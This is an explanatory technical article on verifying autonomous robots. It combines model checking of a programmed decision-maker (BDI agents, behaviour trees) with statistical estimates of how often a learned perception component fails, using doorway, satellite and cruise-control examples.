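# Testing a robot's learned components and combining the results with model checking of its decision-maker

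## Learned components and decision-makers in an autonomous robot

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions without a person steering it. Many such robots contain a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by a programmer. The usual example is a neural network that reads camera images. Many also contain a *decision-maker*, which chooses the robot's high-level actions (cross, wait, turn back) based on the information it has about the world. Engineers can test the network on labelled images and count its mistakes, and they can automatically check every state the decision-maker can reach. Neither result alone shows that the robot is safe, because even an accurate network can make its few mistakes where they do the most harm, and a faultless decision-maker can still act on wrong information.

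### The closed loop

A delivery robot carrying a parcel along an office corridor comes to a doorway. Its camera records an image, and a laser scanner measures the distance to nearby surfaces. The *perception component* turns these readings into an estimate of the state of the world, such as that the door is open, nobody is standing in it, and the frame is two metres ahead. The decision-maker uses that estimate to pick an action, such as "cross". Low-level control converts "cross" into wheel speeds and corrects them many times a second. Physical dynamics determine what happens next. The motors turn, the robot rolls forward, and somebody may let go of the door. The camera then records a different image and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this a *closed loop* because every action changes what the sensors will pick up next.

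Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the loop as four functions. The sensor gives an observation o = g(s, e), where s is the true state and e is everything else that affects the picture, such as the light. e varies randomly, and nobody knows its exact distribution. Perception gives an estimate ŝ = h(o). A control policy, which here includes both the decision-maker and the low-level control, gives a command u = π(ŝ). The dynamics give the next state, s′ = f(s, u). They assume that π and f are known and deterministic, so all the uncertainty enters through e.

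A safety requirement such as "the robot never drives into a closed door" concerns s, the actual state of the door, but the decision-maker receives only ŝ.

### A programmed decision-maker or a learned policy

Robot builders divide the work between programming and learning in two main ways. In a modular design, a learned perception component feeds a programmed decision-maker. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (Snowdy, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system on a wheeled robot with one arm. Neural object detectors find people, bottles, doors and door buttons in the camera image, and for glass doors a laser scan then locates the door's surface. The decision-maker is a behaviour tree, a ranked hierarchy of conditions and actions that the robot re-evaluates ten times a second. The robot yields if a person comes near, drives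 through if the door is open, and presses the button if the door is closed.

The robot succeeded in 97 of 105 trials, and six of the eight failures came from detection errors. In two of those six, a person was holding the door partly open for the robot, but the perception component kept classifying it as closed. The tree correctly applied its rules for a closed door, so the robot started to press the button.

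The alternative is a learned *policy*, a function that maps observations to actions. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a network called DoorMan as the policy for a humanoid robot. Fifty times a second, it takes in a colour image and the robot's joint readings and outputs target joint angles. The team first trained a "teacher" network in simulation, with access to facts such as the exact position of the door. They then trained a "student" network to imitate the teacher from images alone, and finally trained the student further by trial and error, using little more than a success-or-failure signal. On real doors, DoorMan succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert operators controlling the same robot remotely and 60% for novices.

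Other teams train door policies from human demonstrations, as in *Diffusion Policy for Coordinated Control of a Nonholonomic Mobile Base* (2026), or from a simulated copy of a single filmed door, as in *Video2DoorTraversal* (2026). The policy in *Video2DoorTraversal* was tested 35 times on each of three doors that were not used in its training, and it succeeded 25, 31 and 29 times.

Nothing inside DoorMan has the agreed meaning "the door is open", so the network doesn't divide naturally into a part that perceives and a part that decides. In practice, though, the designs are less distinct. DoorMan runs on top of a separately trained whole-body controller that handles walking. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that the published DoorMan system is a single door-opening policy, with no reported branching between behaviours.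 A builder who wants the robot to choose between the door and a detour has to add a component above the policy to make that choice.

### Why the parts need different evidence

A programmed decision-maker has discrete states that one can list. Suppose the delivery robot's program keeps track of the reported door status (open, closed, no door found), whether a person is near, and the current action (wait, press the button, cross). The program then has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible combinations. Its requirements can be written using the program's own variables, such as "never start to cross while the reported status is closed". *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) bases its method on these properties. An analyst can prove, without modelling the real world, that the decision-maker never deliberately chooses an action that it believes to be unsafe. These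 decision-makers are often *BDI agents*, which are programmed in terms of beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (chosen plans).

A vision network is hard to verify formally, partly because of its size. Even a 640 by 480 colour image consists of 921,600 numbers, and the network that reads it may have millions or billions of parameters. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that this scale rules out formal verification for most realistic networks. The deeper obstacle, which a faster computer would not remove, is that nobody can write down what the network should do. *CAMUS* (2019) gives the argument for pedestrians. To state that a network detects every pedestrian in an image, one must first be able to tell from the pixels whether the image contains a pedestrian, and anyone who could do that without error would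 have solved the problem the network was meant to solve.

Defining the concept by its parts does not help much, because the parts have no definition in pixels either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) makes this point about defining a pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. The same problem arises if "a picture of a clear doorway" is defined in terms of "frame", "gap" and "panel".

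A clear doorway can be defined physically, for instance as a door that stands at least 80 degrees open with nothing between the posts. The requirement on the perception component is then that the report ŝ should be "clear" when the true state s is clear. Mitra and colleagues make the same point about lane markings, which are impractical to specify by colour but easy to specify by the true distance to the middle of the lane. No analysis of the network alone can prove such a requirement, because the requirement also depends on how the world produces images. Testers must therefore collect images together with the true state and count how often the report is correct. Those images must also resemble the ones the robot will meet. According to *Enhancing Door-Status Detection for Autonomous Mobile Robots during Environment-Specific Operational Use* (2022), a moving robot seldom gets the clear, well-framed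 view of a door that training pictures tend to show.

Practice follows this division. In *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*, Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021) surveyed the methods that three British research hubs had used. The hubs had mostly used model checking for symbolic agents, and software testing and automated analysis of specific low-level properties for neural networks. A learned policy such as DoorMan combines the difficulties of both, because its inputs are images and it has no list of decisions to check. Much of the evidence about it therefore consists of counts of outcomes over whole runs.

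### Model checking and temporal properties

*Model checking* is an automatic, exhaustive check of whether every behaviour of a model satisfies a formally stated property. The properties are usually temporal, meaning they concern the order of events. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) lists the common operators: X for "in the next step", F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until".

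Suppose the delivery robot's program has two rules: start crossing when the report is "open", and keep going until it is through. The property G (closed → X ¬crossing) requires that whenever the report is "closed", the robot is not crossing one step later. A model checker considers all sequences of reports and finds one that breaks the property. In that sequence, the report is "open", the robot starts crossing, somebody lets go of the door, the report changes to "closed", and the robot keeps going. With a third rule that stops the robot when the report is "closed", the property holds for every sequence, including those not covered by any test run. The property F through ("the robot eventually gets through") still fails, because the door may stay closed forever.

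### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A *Markov chain* is a model in which the next state is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Let the robot stand before a closed door and look at it once every few seconds. The chain has three states: waiting, past the door, and collision. At each look, with invented numbers:

- with probability 0.30 somebody has opened the door and the robot passes;
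- with probability 0.02 the door is closed but the report is "open", and the robot drives into it;
- with probability 0.68 nothing changes and the robot looks again.

Let x be the probability that the robot, starting from the waiting state, ever reaches the collision state. It can collide at the current look, with probability 0.02, or remain waiting, with probability 0.68, and again have probability x of colliding. Hence x = 0.02 + 0.68x, which gives x = 0.02 / 0.32 = 0.0625. An error of 2% per look leads to a collision in one visit out of sixteen because the robot can look repeatedly during a visit. The probability of a collision within the first three looks is 0.02 × (1 + 0.68 + 0.68²), or about 4.3%.

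The calculation assumes that each observation is independent. This may not hold for cases like the half-open door in the trials by Snowdy and colleagues, because the same door at the same angle tends to produce the same mistake.

A *Markov decision process* adds choices, so the transition probabilities depend on the action taken. In a small example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot on a grid can choose to go east or southeast. If it chooses east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. The delivery robot could likewise have a second option while it waits, a detour that ends in a collision with probability 0.01 and otherwise gets it past the door. Its collision probability would then be 1% if it always takes the detour, 6.25% if it always looks again, and somewhere in between for any other way of choosing.

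*Probabilistic model checking* computes such figures automatically, as the probability that a temporal property holds in a model with random transitions. For a Markov decision process, it gives the lowest and highest values over all possible ways of choosing actions, and it can return the choices that achieve the best value. The models can be large; Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with Markov chains of more than ten billion states.

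### Estimates from runs and from images

*Statistical model checking* estimates the probability of a property from many simulated runs, with a stated statistical error. Simulating the doorway chain 10,000 times would produce about 625 collisions, though rarely exactly 625. The method suits models too large or complicated for exact calculation, and it works best when the model leaves no choices open and the property concerns a limited period.

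Suppose many analysts each repeat the 10,000 runs and report the observed share of collisions plus or minus half a percentage point. About 96 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true value of 6.25%. The proportion of intervals that contain the true value is the *confidence level*. It describes the method rather than any single interval, which either contains the true value or does not. It is unrelated to the "confidence" score that an object detector's network outputs for each detection.

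A figure like the 2% in the chain usually comes from a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts, for each true class or state, how often the network reported each possible answer. *Development and Adaptation of Robotic Vision in the Real-World* (2024) has data that could fill one row. A robot took 40 images of a door that stayed closed, and two detectors judged them, one general and one adapted to the robot's surroundings.

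| True state: closed | Reported closed | Reported open | No door reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted detector | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| General detector | 5 | 4 | 31 |

If the decision-maker waits whenever no door is reported, the 31 misses only delay the robot, but the four false reports of "open" send it into the door. Those four reports are 10% of the 40 pictures. Replacing 0.02 with 0.10 (and 0.68 with 0.60) raises the collision probability to 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. The adapted detector made no false reports of "open", so the same calculation gives a collision probability of exactly zero, but forty pictures of one door are not enough evidence for that.

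A proof about the decision-maker holds for every sequence of reports, but it doesn't establish that the reports are true. The counts describe only how one network did on one set of images. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes and extends an approach that combines the two kinds of evidence by putting statistical bounds on the perception error into a formal analysis of the parts whose behaviour is known. Fisher and colleagues warn that such results have to fit together, since the verification of one component may rest on an unchecked assumption about another. What may an engineer conclude about the whole robot from a proof about one part and measurements of another?

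## Model checking the decision-maker

### How a BDI agent runs

A BDI agent repeats a fixed loop, the *reasoning cycle*. It keeps a store of beliefs, which are short statements such as "the door is open", and a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. The agent "believes" a statement only in the sense that the statement is in the store or follows from the stored beliefs by rules in the program.

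*Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) describes the cycle of Jason, an agent programming language. The agent first updates its beliefs from its sensors and messages, and records each change as an event. It picks one event and looks up the plans that this event triggers. Every plan has a *guard*, a condition on the beliefs that must hold before the plan can start, and the agent discards the plans whose guard fails. It commits to one of the remaining plans, which becomes an intention. The agent then carries out the next step of one intention, for instance by telling the low-level control to drive forward, and begins a new cycle. A four-step plan therefore takes at least four cycles, and the agent's beliefs can change before it finishes.

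Sensors produce numbers, so another component has to turn them into beliefs for the agent. In a satellite controller from *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, a program called the abstraction engine does this. When the fuel pressure at a thruster's outlet drops below 1, it adds the belief that the thruster is broken. In a robot with a camera, a learned perception component does much of this work. For robots in the nuclear industry, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) recommend in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that a BDI agent choose the next waypoint and schedule tasks, while machine learning is limited to narrower jobs such as classifying images. They prefer an agent for the high-level decisions because its logic is explicit, so people can inspect it and tools can verify it.

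### Checking the agent's own code

Ordinary model checking examines a model of the program, and the model may differ from the program. *Program model checking* instead runs the program itself through all its possible executions. Java PathFinder does this for Java, using a virtual machine that records each point where the execution could have continued differently, returns there and tries the next option. Raimondi explains in a workshop tutorial that these choice points include user input, random choices and the order in which parallel threads run. The code between two choice points counts as one state.

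Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) adapts Java PathFinder to BDI agents. The interpreter for the agent language *Gwendolen* is written in Java, so AJPF can run it with the agent inside and explore every execution. AJPF also adds operators to the usual temporal ones, including B for what the agent believes and A for the action it last took. Others cover its goals, its intentions and the inputs available to it. The check takes place before the robot goes into service, so it does not slow the agent down in operation.

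The model checker, AJPF, works on Java programs, so it needs code to stand in for the physical world. *Practical Verification* uses a random generator for this. A read through the code first gives a list of every belief that could arrive from outside. Each time the agent acts, the generator supplies a random selection from the list, and AJPF treats each random draw as a choice point and tries all the outcomes. AJPF therefore checks the agent against every sequence of incoming beliefs that the list allows, including sequences that no real door or thruster would produce.

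### A five-line agent

The following agent, invented for illustration and written in slightly simplified Gwendolen, takes the delivery robot through a doorway.

```
1  goal:  through [achieve]
2  +!through : { B person }            <- wait;
3  +!through : { ~B person, ~B open }  <- press_button;
4  +!through : { ~B person, B open }   <- line_up, cross, +through;
5  +through  : { True }                <- report_arrival;
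```

Line 1 gives the agent the goal of being through the door, and "achieve" means that the agent keeps trying until it believes it is through. Lines 2 to 4 are plans for this goal. Each plan's guard is in braces, where ~ means "not", and its steps follow the arrow. The last step of line 4 adds the belief "through", which triggers line 5.

The property to check is G (A cross → B open), which means that whenever the agent issues "cross", it believes the door is open. For simplicity, the trace below evaluates the property at each action, before new beliefs arrive. Two beliefs, "open" and "person", come from outside, so there are four combinations to try after every action.

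1. In the two combinations with a person, the agent selects line 2 and waits. It is then back where it started, with the same goal and no plan under way. The checker recognises the situation and does not explore it again.
2. With nobody near and no belief that the door is open, the agent selects line 3, presses the button and is also back at the start.
3. With nobody near and the door open, it selects line 4 and issues "line_up". Four new combinations follow, and in two of them the belief "open" has gone.
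4. The next step of the plan is "cross". The agent read the guard when it selected the plan and does not read it again, so it issues "cross" without believing that the door is open. The property fails, and the checker prints the path that led there.

The repair is to split line 4, so that the agent has to choose again after lining up:

```
4a +!through : { ~B person, B open, ~B lined_up } <- line_up, +lined_up;
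4b +!through : { ~B person, B open, B lined_up }  <- cross, +through;
```

While the goal remains open, the agent is now either lined up or not, and in each case there are four possible combinations of incoming beliefs. Only one of these eight situations leads to "cross", and in that one the agent believes that the door is open, so the property holds.

The property holds partly because *Practical Verification* treats reasoning as instantaneous and its generator lets incoming beliefs change only when the agent acts. If "open" could disappear between the choice of line 4b and the command to cross, the property would fail again.

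### Rescue robots, satellites and a car

The team applied the method to three systems. The first was a small demonstration with a robot that searches a grid for a person buried in rubble. The second was a satellite controller that engineers had written without verification in mind. The third was an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front. The table gives some of their results, all obtained on a dual-core laptop.

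| System | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue robot, 3 × 3 grid | If it believes it can leave, it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty | 52 | 31 s |
| Rescue robot, 6 × 6 grid | The same | 187 | 14 min 6 s |
| Satellite, no faults | If planning and manoeuvres succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 12 s |
| Satellite, any of three thrusters may break | The same, unless it believes that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
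| Leader of four satellites | If all respond, then after a square formation it eventually believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |
| Car in one lane | It accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe | 7,127 | 6 min 57 s |
| Car changing lanes | It changes lane only when it believes this is safe | 8,366 | 23 min 19 s |

In the satellite study, exhaustive model checking found gaps in the agent's plans that testing had missed. Engineers had already run the controller in simulation, where a "gremlin" program injected hardware failures, and on physical test vehicles that they pushed off course by hand. In one case the plans didn't cover, the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre when a report of a newly broken thruster arrived. In another, a thruster that the agent had just repaired was reported broken again. Both involve information changing at an awkward moment, like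 the door that closes while the delivery robot lines up. The programmers added plans for these cases.

Several of the properties include an "if" clause because the generator may never supply the beliefs the agent requires to make progress, just as the delivery robot's door may never open. The satellite property assumes that a request for a plan eventually produces one and that carrying out the plan eventually leads to the belief "in position". Properties about what the agent must never do, such as accelerating without believing the gap is safe, need no such assumptions.

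### Joining the proof to the physics

The cruise control shows how a result about beliefs can become part of a result about moving cars. Sarah Loos and colleagues had already analysed the physics in 2011 with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. They proved that cars do not collide if their controllers follow certain rules. The main rule is that a car may accelerate only when the gap in front is safe.

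"Safe" has an exact meaning here. Let the follower have position x_f and speed v_f, and let the leader have x_l and v_l. In the worst case the follower accelerates at its maximum rate A for its whole reaction time ε and then brakes at b, the weakest braking that the model allows. Meanwhile the leader brakes as hard as possible, at B. By the ordinary equations of motion, the follower stops behind the leader if

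x_f + v_f ε + ½Aε² + (v_f + Aε)² / 2b < x_l + v_l² / 2B.

The gap must be more than about 77 metres if both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the reaction time is one second, and A = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared (all invented values).

In tests of the agent, a simulated environment evaluated the inequality and passed on the belief "safe" when it was true. AJPF then proved G (A accelerate → B safe). The argument for the whole car has three parts. KeYmaera shows that cars that follow the rules do not collide, and AJPF shows that the agent follows the rule about accelerating if its beliefs are correct. The third part, that the agent believes "safe" only when the inequality is true, also needs to be shown, but the team state that they assume it. They aimed to show that the agent's extra behaviour, such as seeking the speed limit and keeping to the left lane, does not break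 the safety rules.

The second link is also slightly weaker than it looks. In the KeYmaera model, a moving car without a safe gap has to brake. The agent has a plan that does this, but neither of the study's two properties requires braking. A car that held its speed when the gap became unsafe would satisfy both properties but break the rules the collision proof depends on. Anyone who combines two proofs in this way has to check each assumption of one against the conclusions of the other.

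### What the proof covers

An ordinary safety requirement has the form G ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. *Practical Verification* replaces it with G B ¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. The new formula describes the agent's stored beliefs rather than the world. For the repaired doorway agent, the proof shows that the robot never sets off through a door unless it believes that the door is open. The proof does not depend on that belief being true, so it would remain valid even if the camera were blocked.

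The doorway agent has a second gap of this kind. It adds the belief "through" as soon as it issues "cross", whether or not the wheels have turned. A property such as "the agent eventually believes that it is through" may therefore hold even if the robot is stuck on the threshold. The rescue robot updates its own position in the same way, and the team warn that this would be dangerous in practice.

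To get from beliefs to facts, one adds assumptions about the sensors and motors. For the rescue robot, AJPF had proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes that it has visited every square. The team then added three premises:

- the robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square;
- it believes it has reached a square exactly when it is there;
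- the person does not move.

An automatic theorem prover derived from these premises that the robot finds the person. The third premise is easy to overlook, and the proof fails without it. The result also depends on the background assumption that the language interpreter turns sensor signals into beliefs correctly and in time.

The team argue that writing out the premises is an advantage. A detailed simulation also rests on assumptions, but they are buried in its code, where users of the result may never find them. This is a good argument for the method, but the premises can still be false. The first, for instance, is false of every camera-based detector, since all of them make some mistakes. When a premise is false, the theorem gives no information about the actual robot, including how often it will fail. Calculating the failure rate requires a model with probabilities.

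### Adding probabilities to the agent

*Practical Verification* describes the kind of theorem one would like to have, for example that if sensors and actions each work 98% of the time, there is a 97% chance that the agent never comes to believe it is in a bad state. AJPF cannot compute such probabilities, but PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013) therefore extended AJPF to explore the agent's program and export a model that other checkers can read. PRISM can then analyse the model with probabilities, or SPIN, a general-purpose checker, can verify temporal properties. The 2013 paper claims that this improves efficiency, while the journal version, *Two-stage agent program verification* (2018), claims only a potential improvement. AJPF still has to run the agent through all its executions once,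 which is the slow part.

Adding probabilities to the model makes it possible to calculate how likely a property is to fail. Suppose the original doorway agent has a 0.05 probability of losing the belief "open" while the robot lines up. AJPF reports that the property fails. PRISM would report that it fails with probability 0.05, because the agent eventually selects line 4 and then always goes on to cross. For the repaired agent, the probability of failure is zero, whatever probabilities one enters.

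Izzo and colleagues avoid AJPF by simplifying the agent. Jason handles one event and one action per cycle and leaves open how the agent picks the event, the plan and the intention. Every open choice adds states to a model. Their *limited instruction set agent* (LISA) responds to all current events at once and advances all its active plans in parallel, which removes two of the three choices. It also treats goals as ordinary beliefs. The agent's state then consists of its current beliefs, the latest changes to them and its position in each plan.

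In a later paper, *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018) prove when each type of model is suitable. If no two plans have the same triggering condition, the agent never has to choose between plans, and a Markov chain describes it. If some plans share a condition, the model is a Markov decision process. In both cases, the programmer must supply the probabilities of incoming beliefs and of the outcomes of actions. A translator then generates the PRISM model within tens of milliseconds.

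Their example is an unmanned boat that searches for mines. In its program, the sea becomes too rough with probability 0.5, after ten cycles on average. When the boat requests instructions, its operators tell it either to continue (probability 0.6) or to abort (probability 0.4). If it has missed part of an area, it can go back at once or finish the rest first. With this choice left open, the model has 270,268 states, and the probability of completing the mission within 100 steps is at least 0.6357 however the boat chooses. A version with extra conditions that remove the choice has 157,072 states and a probability of 0.6389. PRISM took about 38 seconds to build each model and about two seconds to compute the probability. Izzo and colleagues suggest that, because the model needs building only once, an agent could also query it during a mission and select the plan most likely to succeed.

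Four decimal places are more than the inputs justify. The programmer supplied the 0.5 and the 0.6, and the answer is only as accurate as those figures. The basic theorem in the 2016 paper also assumes that sensor events and the outcomes of actions have independent probability distributions. Repeated looks at the same half-open door would break that assumption. Izzo and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which allows the environment to be a separate Markov chain with probabilities that depend on its current state, but using it still requires finding out what those probabilities are.

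### Simulating a whole robot program

Many robots use a behaviour tree instead of a BDI agent and run as separate programs that exchange messages through ROS 2, the Robot Operating System. In *AS2FM*, Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) present a tool that translates such a system into a network of Markov decision processes. They then apply statistical model checking to the network, with a permitted error of 0.01 and 95% confidence.

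Henkel and colleagues' case study is an assembly robot that moves a block. If the block falls from the gripper, the robot should start a recovery routine within a time limit. The model consists of 14 communicating state machines, and the block falls half the time. The checker gave a probability of correct behaviour of 0.499. The simulated runs showed that the robot failed because the tree checked for a fallen block only before the movement started, not during it. Henkel and colleagues replaced one node of the tree with a version that keeps checking, and the probability rose to 1. Each model check took less than a second.

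This is the same fault as in line 4 of the doorway agent, which reads its guard once and then carries on. AJPF and AS2FM find it in different ways. AJPF runs the agent's actual code. AS2FM reads the actual behaviour tree, but engineers have to write the state machines for the robot's skills and surroundings by hand, so a mistake in the real program behind a skill would not appear in the model. When AJPF reports that a property holds, the result covers every execution it explored, while AS2FM's result of 1 is an estimated probability with a permitted error of 0.01. A fault that occurs in one run out of 10,000 would lower the true probability by only 0.0001, and Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases.

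In return, simulation scales better. Henkel and colleagues compared AS2FM with BehaVerify, which checks behaviour trees exhaustively, on a robot that moves around a square grid. BehaVerify was faster up to a side length of about 110, but its running time grew exponentially with the size of the grid, while AS2FM's grew linearly. The comparison uses only one of the two scaling examples published for BehaVerify, because Henkel and colleagues considered the other tailored to that tool's optimisation.

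### State explosion and the hand-made world

Exhaustive checking slows down quickly because each additional yes-or-no belief doubles the number of input combinations. Two beliefs give four combinations after every action, and ten give 1,024. This *state explosion* limited the satellite study. The team wanted to prove that the satellite reaches its position if it can repair broken thrusters, but with faults possible in all three, the model became too large to build in reasonable time. They proved it only for faults in one thruster, which took about nine minutes and 2,754 states. The tools also cause some of the delay. When the rescue robot's grid grew from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6, the number of states rose less than fourfold but the time rose 27-fold. The team attribute this to Gwendolen's slow handling of logical rules.

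One remedy is to check agents separately. In the rescue scenario, where a second robot lifts rubble, proving that the searcher reports what it finds took 18 seconds, and proving that the lifter acts on such a report took 7. Combining the two proofs into a result for the pair takes a few lines of logic and the assumption that messages arrive. Checking both robots together took 78 seconds. The other remedy is to restrict the inputs, as in the satellite study, where most checks considered a single target position. The proof then covers only the chosen inputs, which weakens the claim that the agent behaves correctly whatever it receives. The team reply that they publish the list of inputs with each result, so readers can see what it leaves out.

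The list is itself a model of the world, made by a person. For the satellite, the team derived the possible beliefs from the code of the abstraction engine, which makes omissions less likely, but they did this by hand and hoped to automate it. People also disagree about whether to include inputs that seem impossible. The cruise-control check included cases in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once. Some may consider this wasted effort, but the team point out that a faulty sensor might report exactly that. Their argument is more convincing for a learned detector, since a network can easily report a person in a doorway in one image and an empty doorway in the next.

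Changes to the robot add to the work of model checking. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, consider agents that replace an action when it stops working, for example after a Mars rover's usual route becomes blocked. They assume that changed plans normally require a new check, and they propose research into when that check could be skipped.

In a probabilistic model, the modeller must assign a probability to each possible input. Henkel and colleagues' block falls half the time because they set that probability to 0.5, so the 0.499 result reveals a fault in the tree but is little evidence of how often a real gripper drops things. In a model of the delivery robot, the corresponding number would be the probability that the perception component reports "open" in front of a closed door. Analysing the agent's code cannot provide that probability.

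## Estimating how often a learned component fails

A component's failure probability has to be estimated from tests. In one test, 40 pictures of a closed door gave estimates of 10% for the general detector and zero for the adapted one. Another 40 pictures would probably give different counts. If each picture is an independent random trial, one can calculate how far the true rate may be from the observed one.

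### What a given number of trials can show

Suppose the component fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and no trial affects another. The probability of exactly k failures in n trials is then

C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials fail. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses this formula in reverse. For 95% confidence, its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower end is the value at which k or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, or zero if there were no failures. For the general detector's four failures in 40, the interval runs from 2.8% to 23.7%.

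*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) notes that this interval contains the true value with at least the stated confidence, whatever p is. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) proves that another method from the verification literature never gives a narrower interval.

A safety engineer often needs only the upper end and can put the whole 5% on that side. With no failures, the calculation becomes very simple. The chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n, which equals 0.05 when

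p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This upper bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the adapted detector's 40 clean pictures, the bound is 7.2%. In the doorway chain, a 7.2% rate of false "open" reports would cause a collision in about 19% of visits.

If a component passes a thousand trials without failing, its true failure rate could still be 0.3%. Showing that it fails no more than once in a million trials takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If a person needs ten seconds to check each picture, checking 3 million would take almost a year of working day and night. Any failure during testing increases the number of trials needed.

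| Failures | 95% upper bound after 1,000 trials | Trials needed to claim 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.47% | about 1,580 |
| 2 | 0.63% | about 2,100 |
| 5 | 1.05% | about 3,500 |

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that, if the true rate were worse than the bound, the component would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. This is different from a 95% probability that the component is good enough. Calculating that probability requires stating how plausible each failure rate was before testing.

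Their example is the safety protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in Britain. The target for its hardwired backup was one failure in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system must act. The target for the software-based primary system was less strict, at one in 1,000. By the formula above, 99% confidence in the stricter target requires about 46,000 demands without a failure.

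*Hoeffding's inequality* gives a sample size that one can fix before testing starts. The observed rate will lie within e of the true rate, with probability at least 1 − d, if the number of trials is at least

ln(2/d) / (2e²).

Hoeffding's inequality requires about 18,400 trials to estimate a failure rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, and 184 million to estimate it to within 0.0001. It holds for every possible failure rate, so it requires more trials than necessary when failures are rare. If 18,400 trials produce no failures, it guarantees only that the true rate is within one percentage point of zero, whereas the exact bound is 0.016%.

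### Weighting failure rates by use

A failure rate also depends on which images the component receives. The *operational profile* is the distribution of situations and inputs that the robot meets in use. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, define a network's failure probability with its help: take every input on which the network's answer is wrong, and add up the probabilities of meeting those inputs. Nobody can list all possible images, so in practice engineers group them into situations. If situation i makes up a share w_i of use and the component fails in it at rate p_i, the overall rate is

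p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_m p_m.

Suppose a component fails on 0.1% of day images and 5% of night images. In a building where the robot works at night 10% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. In a building where it works at night 50% of the time, the rate is 2.55%. The same component fails more than four times as often in the second building.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) applied this idea to the object detector YOLOv12, using a public set of driving images. They measured recall, the share of people in the images that the detector found. Across all conditions, it found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65.3%. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only five of 22. The overall recall barely reflects this weakness because the data contain so few foggy images.

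The 22 cases are also too few to measure the weakness well. The Clopper-Pearson interval for a recall of five in 22 is 8% to 45%. Herd and colleagues instead use a Bayesian estimate, which starts from an assumed value and moves away from it as evidence accumulates. In the fog, a starting value of 50% gives an estimated recall of 25%, while 10% gives 22% and 90% gives 28%. In clear daylight, with 4,242 cases, starting from 10% or 90% instead of 50% changes the estimate by only 0.02 percentage points.

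The method also needs correct labels for the conditions. When Herd and colleagues deliberately relabelled some clear-day results as fog, even a small share of mislabelled results visibly raised the estimated recall in fog.

The shares w_i need estimating too. Suppose a robot's log contains 20 trips, two of them at night. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns groups of language-model agents, argues that a single prior belief about usage is hard to defend when the log is so small. It uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which considers all priors of a given total weight. If that weight equals two extra trips, the share of night use lies between 2/22 (9%) and 4/22 (18%), and the failure rate in the day-and-night example lies between 0.55% and 0.99%. A log of 2,000 trips with 200 at night would narrow the range for the share to 9.99% to 10.09%.

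Published test scores have the same weakness. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Its average score could be anywhere between the two, depending on the assumed mix of tasks.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

A simulator can produce difficult situations on demand, so the engineer needs fewer runs when failures are rare. In *importance sampling*, the engineer tests difficult cases far more often than the robot would meet them, then gives each one a smaller weight when counting failures. The weight is the case's probability in use divided by its probability in the test.

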